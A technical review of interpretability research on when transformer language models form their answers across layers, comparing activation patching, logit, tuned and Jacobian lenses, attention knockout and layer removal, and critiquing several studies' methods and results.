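| Retrieval, Pythia-2.8b | The question | 15–16 of 32 | 47–50% |
| Retrieval, Pythia-2.8b | The answer | by 27 of 32 | 84% |
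| True or stated fact, Llama-3.1-8B | Which source to follow | 12–16 of 32 | 38–50% |
| True or stated fact, Llama-3.1-8B | The answer | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Months and weekdays, Llama-3.1-8B | The offset | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Months and weekdays, Llama-3.1-8B | The sum | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| "Able" or "unable", LLaMA-3-8B | Enough to fix the answer | about 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Multiple choice, Olmo 7B | The place of the correct option | 24 of 32 | 75% |
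| Multiple choice, Olmo 7B | An unusual answer letter | 29 of 32 | 91% |
| Forbidden word, Qwen2.5-7B | Most of the prohibition's effect | last 2 of 28 | above 90% |

The experiments used different patches and thresholds, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, what the prompt asks for tends to appear around the middle of the network, and the answer itself often appears in the last third, though the architecture doesn't require either. When the prompt has already set up two words to choose between, the middle layers can be enough to determine the answer.

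### How patching can mislead

The first choice in any patching experiment is how to make the two runs differ. Zhang and Nanda revisited Meng's experiment on feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, using 145 pairs of facts. When they added noise to the subject, they found the same clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. When they replaced the subject with another one, the peak nearly disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored together.

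Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that don't occur on normal text, and that this breaks some of its mechanisms. In GPT-2 Small, one head in the first layer normally helps with the sentences about Mary and John by detecting the repeated name, but with noise it appeared to harm performance. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise-based results illusory, though, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. Meng's early site may well be real, but how strongly it stands out depends on the method.

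The choice of score also affects which components patching detects. Measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer, because the probability in the damaged run may already be near zero and cannot fall much further. GPT-2 Small has two well-known heads of this kind. When Zhang and Nanda replaced names, they detected one of these heads using probabilities and both using logit differences.

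Probabilities can also make a gradual change look like a sudden decision. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the logit difference between them rises steadily from −6 to +6 over twelve layers. The probability of the second answer then goes from almost 0 to almost 1, but about three quarters of that rise happens in the middle four layers.

Patching at the end of the network is guaranteed to affect the output whatever the method, so a late site appears in every study, while the intermediate sites vary with the method. Agreement between studies that the last few layers matter is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

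Networks can also compensate for an intervention. A backup component does little in a normal run but takes over when the main component fails. If researchers disable only the main component, the answer stays the same and that component looks unimportant. Minder and colleagues designed their search for important layers to handle a related problem. Patching attention outputs in the middle layers may bring the source answer into the last position, but later attention blocks may then suppress it. Their procedure finds these "inhibition layers" and patches them as well, until the source answer has a high probability at the top of the network.

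Layers that undo a patch may be processing conflicting information as they normally would, rather than acting as backups, because they still read from the unpatched columns of the base prompt. Either way, the results are biased towards late layers, because the later a patch is made, the fewer layers remain that can undo it, until none remain at the top of the network.

Finally, the patching code can have bugs. In the first version of Rana's paper, each patch reused a stored state that earlier patches had already modified, and Rana reran all the experiments for the second version. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) appended a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each question, then copied the state at one layer from the correct run into the incorrect run. Average recovery was about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 in Mistral 7B, with a very wide spread in Mistral. In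 StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 at every layer, including the first. Marín traced the StableLM result to an indexing error that inserted a nearly final state at every layer, and excluded the model.

The code may well have had that fault, but a correct patch should give full recovery at every layer in this design. The two runs differ only in their last token, so all the earlier columns are identical. Copying the last column's state from the correct run at any layer therefore turns the incorrect run into the correct one, so recovery must be exactly 1 from the embedding upwards. By that standard, the two models Marín kept look more suspicious than the one he excluded. StableLM-2's results are not right either, since its recovery averaged 1.38 on one group of questions.

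The patches may have gone to a different position, or the appended answers may have been longer than one token, as the paper's sample answers are. Until someone reruns the experiment, we can learn little from it about where models reject wrong answers. Two quick tests would catch many such faults. Copying a run's own state back into it must change nothing, which Rana's corrected code now checks, and copying the readout must reproduce the source run exactly.

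## What layer-by-layer readouts show about when an answer forms

Patching shows at which layers a swap can change the answer. Researchers use lenses to see which answer a model favours at each layer of an ordinary run. A lens needs a stand-in for the layers that have not yet run, and the choice of stand-in can change the layer at which the answer seems to appear.

### Three lenses on one question

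All three lenses finish with the model's own output step. They differ in what they do to the state h(l, i) first:

- Logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h(l, i)))
- Tuned lens: softmax(W · norm(A(l) · h(l, i) + b(l)))
- Jacobian lens: softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h(l, i)))

The logit lens decodes each layer's state as it is, as if the remaining layers would add nothing. This assumes that the direction representing "Paris" at the output also represents "Paris" halfway up the network. The assumption is safest near the top, where few layers remain to add to the state.

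For each layer l, the tuned lens uses a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l) to approximate all the remaining layers. Researchers train both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because this training rewards the use of any clue to the final output, the lens may predict an answer that the model has not yet computed.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. Its matrix is an average of derivatives:

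J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Each derivative is a matrix showing how a tiny change to each number in a state would change each number in a last-layer state, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens. The lens ranks tokens by how strongly the state would push the model towards producing them, now or later, in an average context. This assumes that the effects of tiny changes are a good guide to the effect of the whole state, and that the average context resembles the current one. The lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

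The three readouts can give completely different results for the same state. Gurnee and colleagues applied them to a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", with the planet Mars as the intermediate step. Their layer numbers run from 0 to 100 and give depth as a percentage.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 38% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
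| Above about 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens shows the answer at 38% depth, before either of the other lenses shows Mars. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects what kind of word must come next and outputs the most likely word of that kind. They compared the lenses on six kinds of task with a known intermediate step. The J-lens recovered the step most reliably in all six, while the tuned lens did worst. On two-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as deleting either other lens's direction.

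The order is reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. So the depth at which an answer "appears" depends on whether the readout is meant to show what a good predictor could infer from the state or what the state would tend to make the model say.

### The Hard Decision Layer

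The most specific claim about when an answer forms comes from a logit-lens study, *The Hard Decision Layer*. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Every question had four options, and every prompt ended with an opening bracket so that the next token would be a letter. At each layer, they ranked the letters A to D by their logit-lens scores at the answer-start position.

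They define the Hard Decision Layer as the one where the letter that the model finally chooses climbs most in the average ranking. (The printed formula has the sign the wrong way round, but the text is clear.) These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Hard Decision Layer | Depth | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
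| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The layer was nearly the same across datasets, except on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it was layer 23 in Llama and layer 33 in Granite. In Qwen and Llama, it also stayed the same when the questions had three or five options.

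Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, and most scores before the jump are close to that. Mistral's score of 0.45 is higher, so its eventual answers were partly readable earlier. Qwen's gain of 0.61 is the largest across the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, and the smallest is 0.06, for Mistral on SuperGPQA.

Some layer must show the largest change in any model, so what matters is how much of the change happens there. In Qwen, nearly all of it happens in one layer, where the chosen letter's average rank on CommonsenseQA went from 2.42, about what chance would give, to 1.01. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style dataset, the largest single-layer change was from 2.72 to 1.97, so the eventual answer still ranked about second on average after the supposed decision.

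The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the paper describes them in one place as averages over all the layers before the jump and all the layers after it, and in another as values for single layers. If they are averages, a gradual climb could produce much the same numbers as a jump.

Accuracy seems to climb more gradually across layers on ordinary text. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both the logit lens and the tuned lens to GPT-2 Small. The share of correct top predictions rose by 1 to 2% per layer at first and by 5 to 6% at its steepest, in layers 7 to 9 (numbered from 0 to 11).

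### A decision or a translation

The logit lens can detect a choice only once the state expresses it in a form the output matrix can read, so the "Hard Decision Layer" may not be where the model chooses its answer, despite the name. A near-chance reading at layer 24 of Qwen could mean that the model hasn't chosen yet, that the choice exists at another position, or that it is already at the last position in a form the matrix can't read. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal mention that the state might represent an answer as "b" or "second" before "B".

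Their own experiment with labels suggests that translation plays a part. On one dataset, Qwen's final accuracy was similar with letters (0.72) and Roman numerals (0.77), but the accuracy from layer 25 on was 0.70 with letters and only 0.57 with Roman numerals. The questions and options were the same, so the difference probably reflects how soon each kind of label becomes readable. The patching experiments on Olmo also suggest that translation plays a part, because an option's place in the list and an unusual answer letter had different key layers.

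*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it uses the logit lens and patching on the same task. The models complete puzzles that describe a chain of family relations. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text breaks off at "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In all the models tested, which came from five model families and had up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens began to give words for family relations a high probability about two thirds of the way through the layers.

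The exact depth varied between model families, from shallowest in Phi-4 to deepest in the Qwen2.5 models, but was consistent within most families. The architectures are similar, so Curth and colleagues suspect that training keeps intermediate states more aligned with the output in some families than in others.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles in two ways. One was LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, in this case only for the attention blocks. The other changed all the weights. Both methods taught the models to solve new puzzles of the lengths used in training. After LoRA, the family words became readable at about the same depth as before. After full fine-tuning, they became readable much earlier, especially in the larger models. So two versions of a model can solve the same puzzles even though their answers become readable with the logit lens at different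 depths.

This weakens one of the arguments for the Hard Decision Layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama with LoRA, found the layer in the same place in seven of eight comparisons, and concluded that it is intrinsic to the architecture. But LoRA may change the models too little to move the layer.

Translation can't be the whole explanation. In several of the larger models that Curth and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct word began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. A fixed translation step would come at the same depth for both. Full fine-tuning may also have changed when the models compute the answer, since patching showed that the fully fine-tuned models combined information across positions at all depths.

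A patching test on the multiple-choice questions would help show whether the answer is already present below the Hard Decision Layer. The test would copy the whole state at the last position, just below that layer, from a run on one question into a run on another with a different answer. If the model then outputs the source question's letter, the copied state already held the answer, and the layer mainly made it readable. If the model outputs that letter only when the state is copied from above the layer, something needed for the answer arrived at the layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not intervene on the models, so their results fit both explanations.

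An answer can also become less readable in the last few layers, where the total probability of family words dipped in almost all of Curth and colleagues' models. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step puzzles at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained on.

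### Early guesses and valid options

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to record the top-ranked token at each layer of four open models, which were given Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top readings at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of those first-layer readings had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine." In early layers the state contains little context, so a common word is the safest guess.

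However, the early guess of common tokens may come from the tuned lens itself, since the logit lens ranks rare tokens highest in early layers. The tuned lens adds a constant, b(l), which is the same for every input. If a state contains little information about the next token, training will push this constant towards overall word frequencies. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens differed from the logit lens through the first third of the network almost entirely because of its constant.

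Gupta and colleagues ran two checks. First, they found that the average probability the tuned lens gave to common tokens in early layers matched their average at the output. But a constant fitted to the output would also produce this match. Second, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training objective by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early reading. This is stronger evidence, but it concerns only one token. Neither check shows that the early readings depend on the passage, as they should if they are the model's guesses. Removing the constant, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

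The same doubt applies to the finding that easy words need fewer layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. A lens that returns "the" for most early states will appear correct early whenever the next word is "the".

Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice results don't depend on the lens alone. They gave the models four tasks with fixed answer options, including MMLU, an exam-style test with options A to D, and labelling a text's sentiment as positive or negative. Each prompt included four worked examples. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and their order kept changing in the second half. On sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

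To check this without a lens, they copied the state at the answer-start position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question, at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still output a letter when the patch was at an early layer, but output "positive" or "negative" when it was at a later one. In three of the four models, this switch happened near the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B it did not, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral" near the top although it wasn't an option.

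The patch tests only half of the two-step account, though. It shows when the state at the last position determines what kind of answer the model gives, but not when the model chooses between "positive" and "negative". A patch between two sentiment questions with opposite answers could show that.

### Three bands of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The J-lens gives different results for the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and found three bands. Below about 38% depth, the readings are mostly noise. From there to about 92%, they are often words for abstract concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the next token. In the last few layers, they mostly show the next token.

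In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", after the token "ook", readouts from the middle layers gave "orange" and words such as "imagine" and "thinking". Readouts from the final layers gave "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing.

The middle band can also contain the steps towards an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, the J-lens's top token was 21 at around 71% depth, 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching confirmed this order. Here the answer appears late at least partly because the model has to compute two other numbers first.

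Gurnee and colleagues drew the boundaries from several measurements. They compared the geometry of the J-lens's token directions at every pair of layers, and the layers fell into three blocks. They also followed how the readings change with depth:

- The top J-lens tokens almost never include the model's next token in the early layers. They do so slowly more often through the middle, and much more often in the last few layers.
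- The scores look close to random through the first third of the network. After that, a few tokens stand out clearly, until the contrast falls again near the end.
- In the middle band, the same token tends to stay on top from one position to the next. Near the top of the network, the readings again change from token to token.

At a typical position in the middle band, about 25 token directions were active above chance, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the states. The J-lens therefore does not show most of what a middle-layer state contains.

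As with the patching curves, the results at both ends of the network follow from the method's design. At the layer where the derivatives are taken, J(l) is a multiple of the identity matrix, and normalisation removes the scaling factor. The J-lens therefore gives the same reading as the logit lens, which at the top of the network is the next token. At the bottom, a state holds little information besides its own token. The findings are the middle band and its approximate boundaries. Sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and Gurnee and colleagues found more gradual ones in some models.

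### How well the bands hold up

All of these measurements use the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in the first third of the layers could mean either that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or that the lens fails to read them.

They ran one check that does not use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the embedding of the country that followed with a blend of two countries' embeddings, and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the state at that position shifted roughly in line with the blend. From about 38% depth onward, it stayed close to the state for one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the state for the other. They repeated this with 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

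Something does seem to change at around 38%, but the experiment doesn't support the upper boundary. It also measures how the model resolves the meaning of a word in the prompt, which may happen well before an answer forms at the last position.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to suspect the lens in the early layers. Let f(h) be the average of the last-layer states that follow from a state h, at its own position and later ones. The best linear prediction of f(h) from h, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

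Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

If the states were Gaussian, this slope would equal the average Jacobian exactly, by Stein's lemma. The J-lens would then be the best linear forecast of future last-layer states, apart from a constant. Real states are not Gaussian, and the remaining layers are not linear. Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they were smaller at layers closer to the output. Early readings could therefore be noise even if the early states contain plenty of information.

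They also offer an explanation for the last band. They measured how strongly a change at each position affects the last-layer state at every other position. A small share of position pairs carried most of the effect, and in the late layers a state mainly affected the output at its own position. Few attention blocks remain at that point to move information to other positions, so the next token dominates the reading. When they built the lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, it recovered intermediate concepts better.

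This account is hard to reconcile with a common explanation of why the J-lens works better than the tuned lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, argues that because the tuned lens fits a linear map to the final output, it picks up anything that correlates with that output, including things the model computes only later.

A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation. But if the average Jacobian equalled the least-squares slope, the J-lens would also be a fitted linear map, and we would expect it to skip ahead to "red" as the tuned lens does. Since it finds "color" and "Mars" first, either the Gaussian approximation is inaccurate in the middle layers or the difference arises because the J-lens also includes effects on later positions.

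*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared format that the J-lens can partly read. It is less confident about the details of the structure and predicts that some of them won't carry over to other models. A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B supports this prediction. The layers again formed blocks, but less cleanly, and the middle band looked more like two or three overlapping ones. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer's direction always worked better than swapping the intermediate step's, so those results don't show that the model used the intermediate step. The figures of 38% and 92% are therefore best treated as measurements of Sonnet 4.5 only.

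In an independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. It ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. That result is unsurprising, because the J-lens was also the worst predictor of the next token in Sonnet 4.5. Its worse performance on tokens up to five places ahead is stronger evidence against it, because it is supposed to capture those tokens. However, the test did not look for intermediate steps, where the J-lens has its advantage. The larger of the two models also has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

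As in the Dallas example, even an accurate reading doesn't show that the model uses what the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped the J-lens direction for that language with the direction for another. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often in all of these tasks.

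## What happens when attention or whole layers are removed

Patching suggests that the last position collects most of what it needs for an answer between the middle of the network and about 85% of its depth. If so, cutting this position off from the rest of the prompt should ruin the answer in early layers and have little effect once the information has arrived. Researchers have tested this by blocking attention, overwriting the states of earlier tokens and removing whole layers. The results look contradictory at first, because a late cut destroys the answer on some tasks and makes no difference on others.

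### Blocking attention to the last position

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a test called attention knockout. They used about 1,200 statements per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 XL or GPT-J completed correctly (here with "Apple"). In a normal run, a softmax turns each attention head's match scores into weights that add up to 1. The test changes this as follows:

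1. Choose the tokens to block, for example "Beats Music".
2. In every head of one layer, set the last position's scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.
3. Do the same in the neighbouring layers, so that the window covers 9 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers or 5 of GPT-J's 28.
4. Run the rest of the model as usual and record how far the probability of "Apple" falls. Then move the window and repeat.

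The window has to cover several layers because information blocked in one layer can still arrive through the next. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the relation ("is owned by") in only one layer of GPT-2 XL at a time, the answer's probability barely changed.

With the full windows, blocking the relation lowered the probability by 35 to 45% at the worst point. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but in later layers, from the middle of the model upward. This order held whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence. The last position therefore receives information about what the prompt asks for before it receives information about the subject, as in the retrieval tasks that Variengien and Winsor studied with patching.

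By then, the subject's last token carries information about the subject beyond its name. Geva and colleagues read the token's state with the logit lens and found that, in the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. When they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at that token, the share of related words fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs at that token lowered it by less than 30%.

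Attention then picks out the one attribute the prompt asks for. In 68% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention block at the last position, compared with 31% for feed-forward blocks. In the subject's own state, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention blocks did more than copy the most prominent word. Many of the heads involved had the link between subject and answer in their weights, and most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45 (50% to 94% of the depth). So for factual recall in these two models, upper layers do bring information together.

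A model can also answer correctly without recalling a fact. For example, it can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) judged that 510 of the 1,209 statements used for GPT-2 XL probably allowed such a shortcut. They built separate sets of prompts for recall, shortcuts and guesses, and repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL and on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered for exact recall, as Meng and colleagues had found, while late feed-forward blocks at the last position were critical for shortcuts and guesses. An effect in the late layers can therefore come from the model guessing based on information already at that position, as well as from retrieving new information.

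The early steps also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention blocks contributed more than early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token.

### Overwriting the states of earlier tokens

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, chose a layer and overwrote the states of every token except the current one, including any answer tokens already generated. In one version, they replaced the states with noise, either random vectors of the same length or the original vectors with their numbers shuffled, and then ran the higher layers. In another, they froze the states, so every higher layer received the same copy.

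Freezing the earlier tokens' states tests whether those tokens need further processing, since the current position can still read them in every layer. Noise leaves nothing useful to read, so it tests whether the current position still needs those tokens at all.

All four models have 32 layers. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B named the capitals of 194 countries, answered questions by quoting from a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset) and summarised news articles. Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, added and subtracted single digits. The table gives the lowest layer from which each model did about as well as without the intervention.

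| Task | Model | Frozen states | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | about 16 (50%) | 20–25 (63–78%) |
| Arithmetic | Llemma | 16 (50%) | about 29 (90%) |
| Quoting an answer | Llama 2 | 20 (63%) | 25–27 (78–84%) |
| Quoting an answer | Yi | 25 (78%) | never fully |
| Quoting an answer | Mistral | 30 (94%) | never |
| Summaries | Llama 2 | about 20 (63%) | never |

In prompts about capitals, the word "Italy" needs no more processing after about layer 16, but the last position keeps reading from it for several more layers. This agrees with the knockout results, where the model first fills in the subject's state and attention reads from it later. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" at different layers. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made up to about two thirds of the depth and "Rome" when it was made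 later, the same takeover as in the Dallas example.

Quoting and summarising depend on the text into later layers than naming a capital does. Naming a capital requires one fact about one country, whereas quoting or summarising requires the model to find the next piece of the text at each new word. The depth also varies by model, and Mistral needed intact states almost to the top of the network for quotations but not for capitals. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't explain why.

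Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tried skipping all attention blocks from a given layer upwards. On the three language tasks, the effect was similar to that of shuffling, and Llama 2 could still quote answers when they skipped attention from layer 27 on. On arithmetic, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they started from. They suggest that arithmetic needs attention all the way up because every token in a sum is critical. But Llemma did about as well as usual when the other tokens' states were noise in the top 10% of layers, so it can't have needed those tokens there. Skipping an attention block also removes what the block computes from the current position's own state, which may be what broke the arithmetic.

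Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to answer logic puzzles with "true", "false" or "unknown". Accuracy stayed high when they zeroed the state of every token except the question mark in any of the last five of the model's 12 layers. The question comes at the end of their prompts, so the question mark probably marks the position where the answer starts. If so, the result means that the information had reached that position by layer 7 (counting from 0), though the paper presents it as a finding about punctuation. Keeping only the punctuation preserved accuracy in far fewer layers of a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model.

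At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when the researchers kept only the question mark's state, but badly when they removed much less by zeroing only the full stops. A fall in accuracy after an intervention therefore doesn't always mean that the model has lost information it needs, because the remaining states can also lead it to a wrong answer.

### Skipping, deleting and swapping layers

The tests so far change what one position can read. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, instead asked whether later layers use what an earlier layer has computed. They ran Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion, mostly on ten school arithmetic problems. They skipped one layer s and measured how much this changed the contribution of every later layer l:

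change(l) = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Here c(l) is the vector that layer l adds to the residual stream in the normal run, and c′(l) is what it adds when the model skips layer s. The value for each pair of layers is the largest change at any position in any problem, so a low value means that even the most affected token changed little.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current position. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half makes many largely independent adjustments to the next-token probabilities.

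They then skipped each layer only at positions up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Apart from a few layers at the very top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. The last layer can't have any such effect, because no attention block follows it. But about 40 attention blocks follow the middle layer and could still carry information onwards, so the drop there is a property of the trained model. Because the text was fixed, the experiment measured only influence through attention, not the influence late layers have by helping to choose the next words.

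Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers build little on one another across positions, and it starts to combine information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40 of 64 (63%). After that point, all the earlier computations appear to matter.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. But changing the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. For the layers in between, swapping did less harm than deleting. After a swap, the layer that now runs first can't use its neighbour's output, so neighbouring layers in the middle seem to compute much of their output independently.

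From these tests and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- **Detokenization.** The first layers use nearby tokens to join word pieces into words and names.
- **Feature engineering.** Up to about the middle, the model builds up information about the context but makes little progress towards a particular next word.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, many neurons each raise the scores of certain tokens. These neurons are most common at around 85% of the depth.
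- **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of certain tokens become more common than those that raise them.

Attention outputs are largest relative to feed-forward outputs in the early layers. This suggests that late layers mostly process information that earlier layers have already gathered. But these figures are averages over ordinary text, where most words are easy to predict from the ones before, and they can hide what happens at the one position where a model has to look up an answer. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

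### Is the second half wasted?

Csordás and colleagues think models use the second half of their depth inefficiently. As further evidence, they tried to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. They also found no sign that harder mathematics problems, or questions with more steps, made models rely on later layers.

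Part of the similarity between layers is unavoidable. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) computed a score that equals the number of layers, L, if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. Even if every layer adds something entirely new, of the same size, each state still contains all the earlier additions. Neighbouring states therefore resemble each other, and the score is 2L/(L+1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers. So a score of about 2 doesn't show whether layers are wasted.

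Fifteen of the sixteen models Gahtan and colleagues measured, including Qwen3.5 models with up to 27 billion parameters, scored 20 to 44% below this reference, mainly because different layers add similar things. This supports the idea that layers make many small adjustments in related directions, but they stress that it doesn't show a model could do without the layers.

Some evidence also contradicts the claim that harder problems don't use more depth. Curth and colleagues patched single words in their puzzles about family relations. In longer chains, information left the patched word at an earlier layer, so models spread the work of combining relations over more of the network. Csordás and colleagues had averaged over all the words of an answer, which could hide such a difference, while the puzzles need only a one-word answer. The effect was modest in the original models, and the patching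 used at most 30 stories per setting. The effect was much clearer after full fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models failed on chains longer than any in training and could no longer produce ordinary text. Models that also have to handle general language may have fewer layers to spare for a long chain.

Both groups agree that training makes a difference. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these did use more layers for later steps of a calculation.

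### Which tasks need late attention

These results seem to conflict mostly because the experiments test two different things. Freezing earlier tokens and skipping late layers at earlier positions both test whether the late layers at those positions compute anything that later positions need, and on most tasks they compute little. Knockout and noise test whether the answer-start position still reads from those earlier positions in its own late layers, and on many tasks it does. Both findings can be true because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. For example, attention in layer 24 can read something about Italy that a feed-forward block wrote at layer 10, even if layers 11 to 23 added nothing useful at that position.

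The word "late" also covers different ranges. Csordás and colleagues use it for the second half of the network, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz for the top 30 to 50%. In a model with 32 layers, the last third begins at about layer 22. The model has nearly finished retrieving a capital by then, so it can still give the answer without attention in the last third. The patched models that had to choose between a true and a stated fact, or find the right option in a list, needed attention at layer 24. Cutting attention from layer 22 on should therefore break these tasks, while cutting it from layer 30 on should mostly spare them. Rana's prohibited words are the most extreme case, with most of the prohibition's effect reaching the last position in the last two layers.

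The number of layers removed also matters. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. On a task of looking up the value for a given key, accuracy fell by up to 80 points when one of the first few layers was removed and stayed near perfect when any other layer was. They conclude that retrieval depends mainly on early layers, but removing one late layer leaves the others in place to do the same lookup. Similarly, blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no visible effect.

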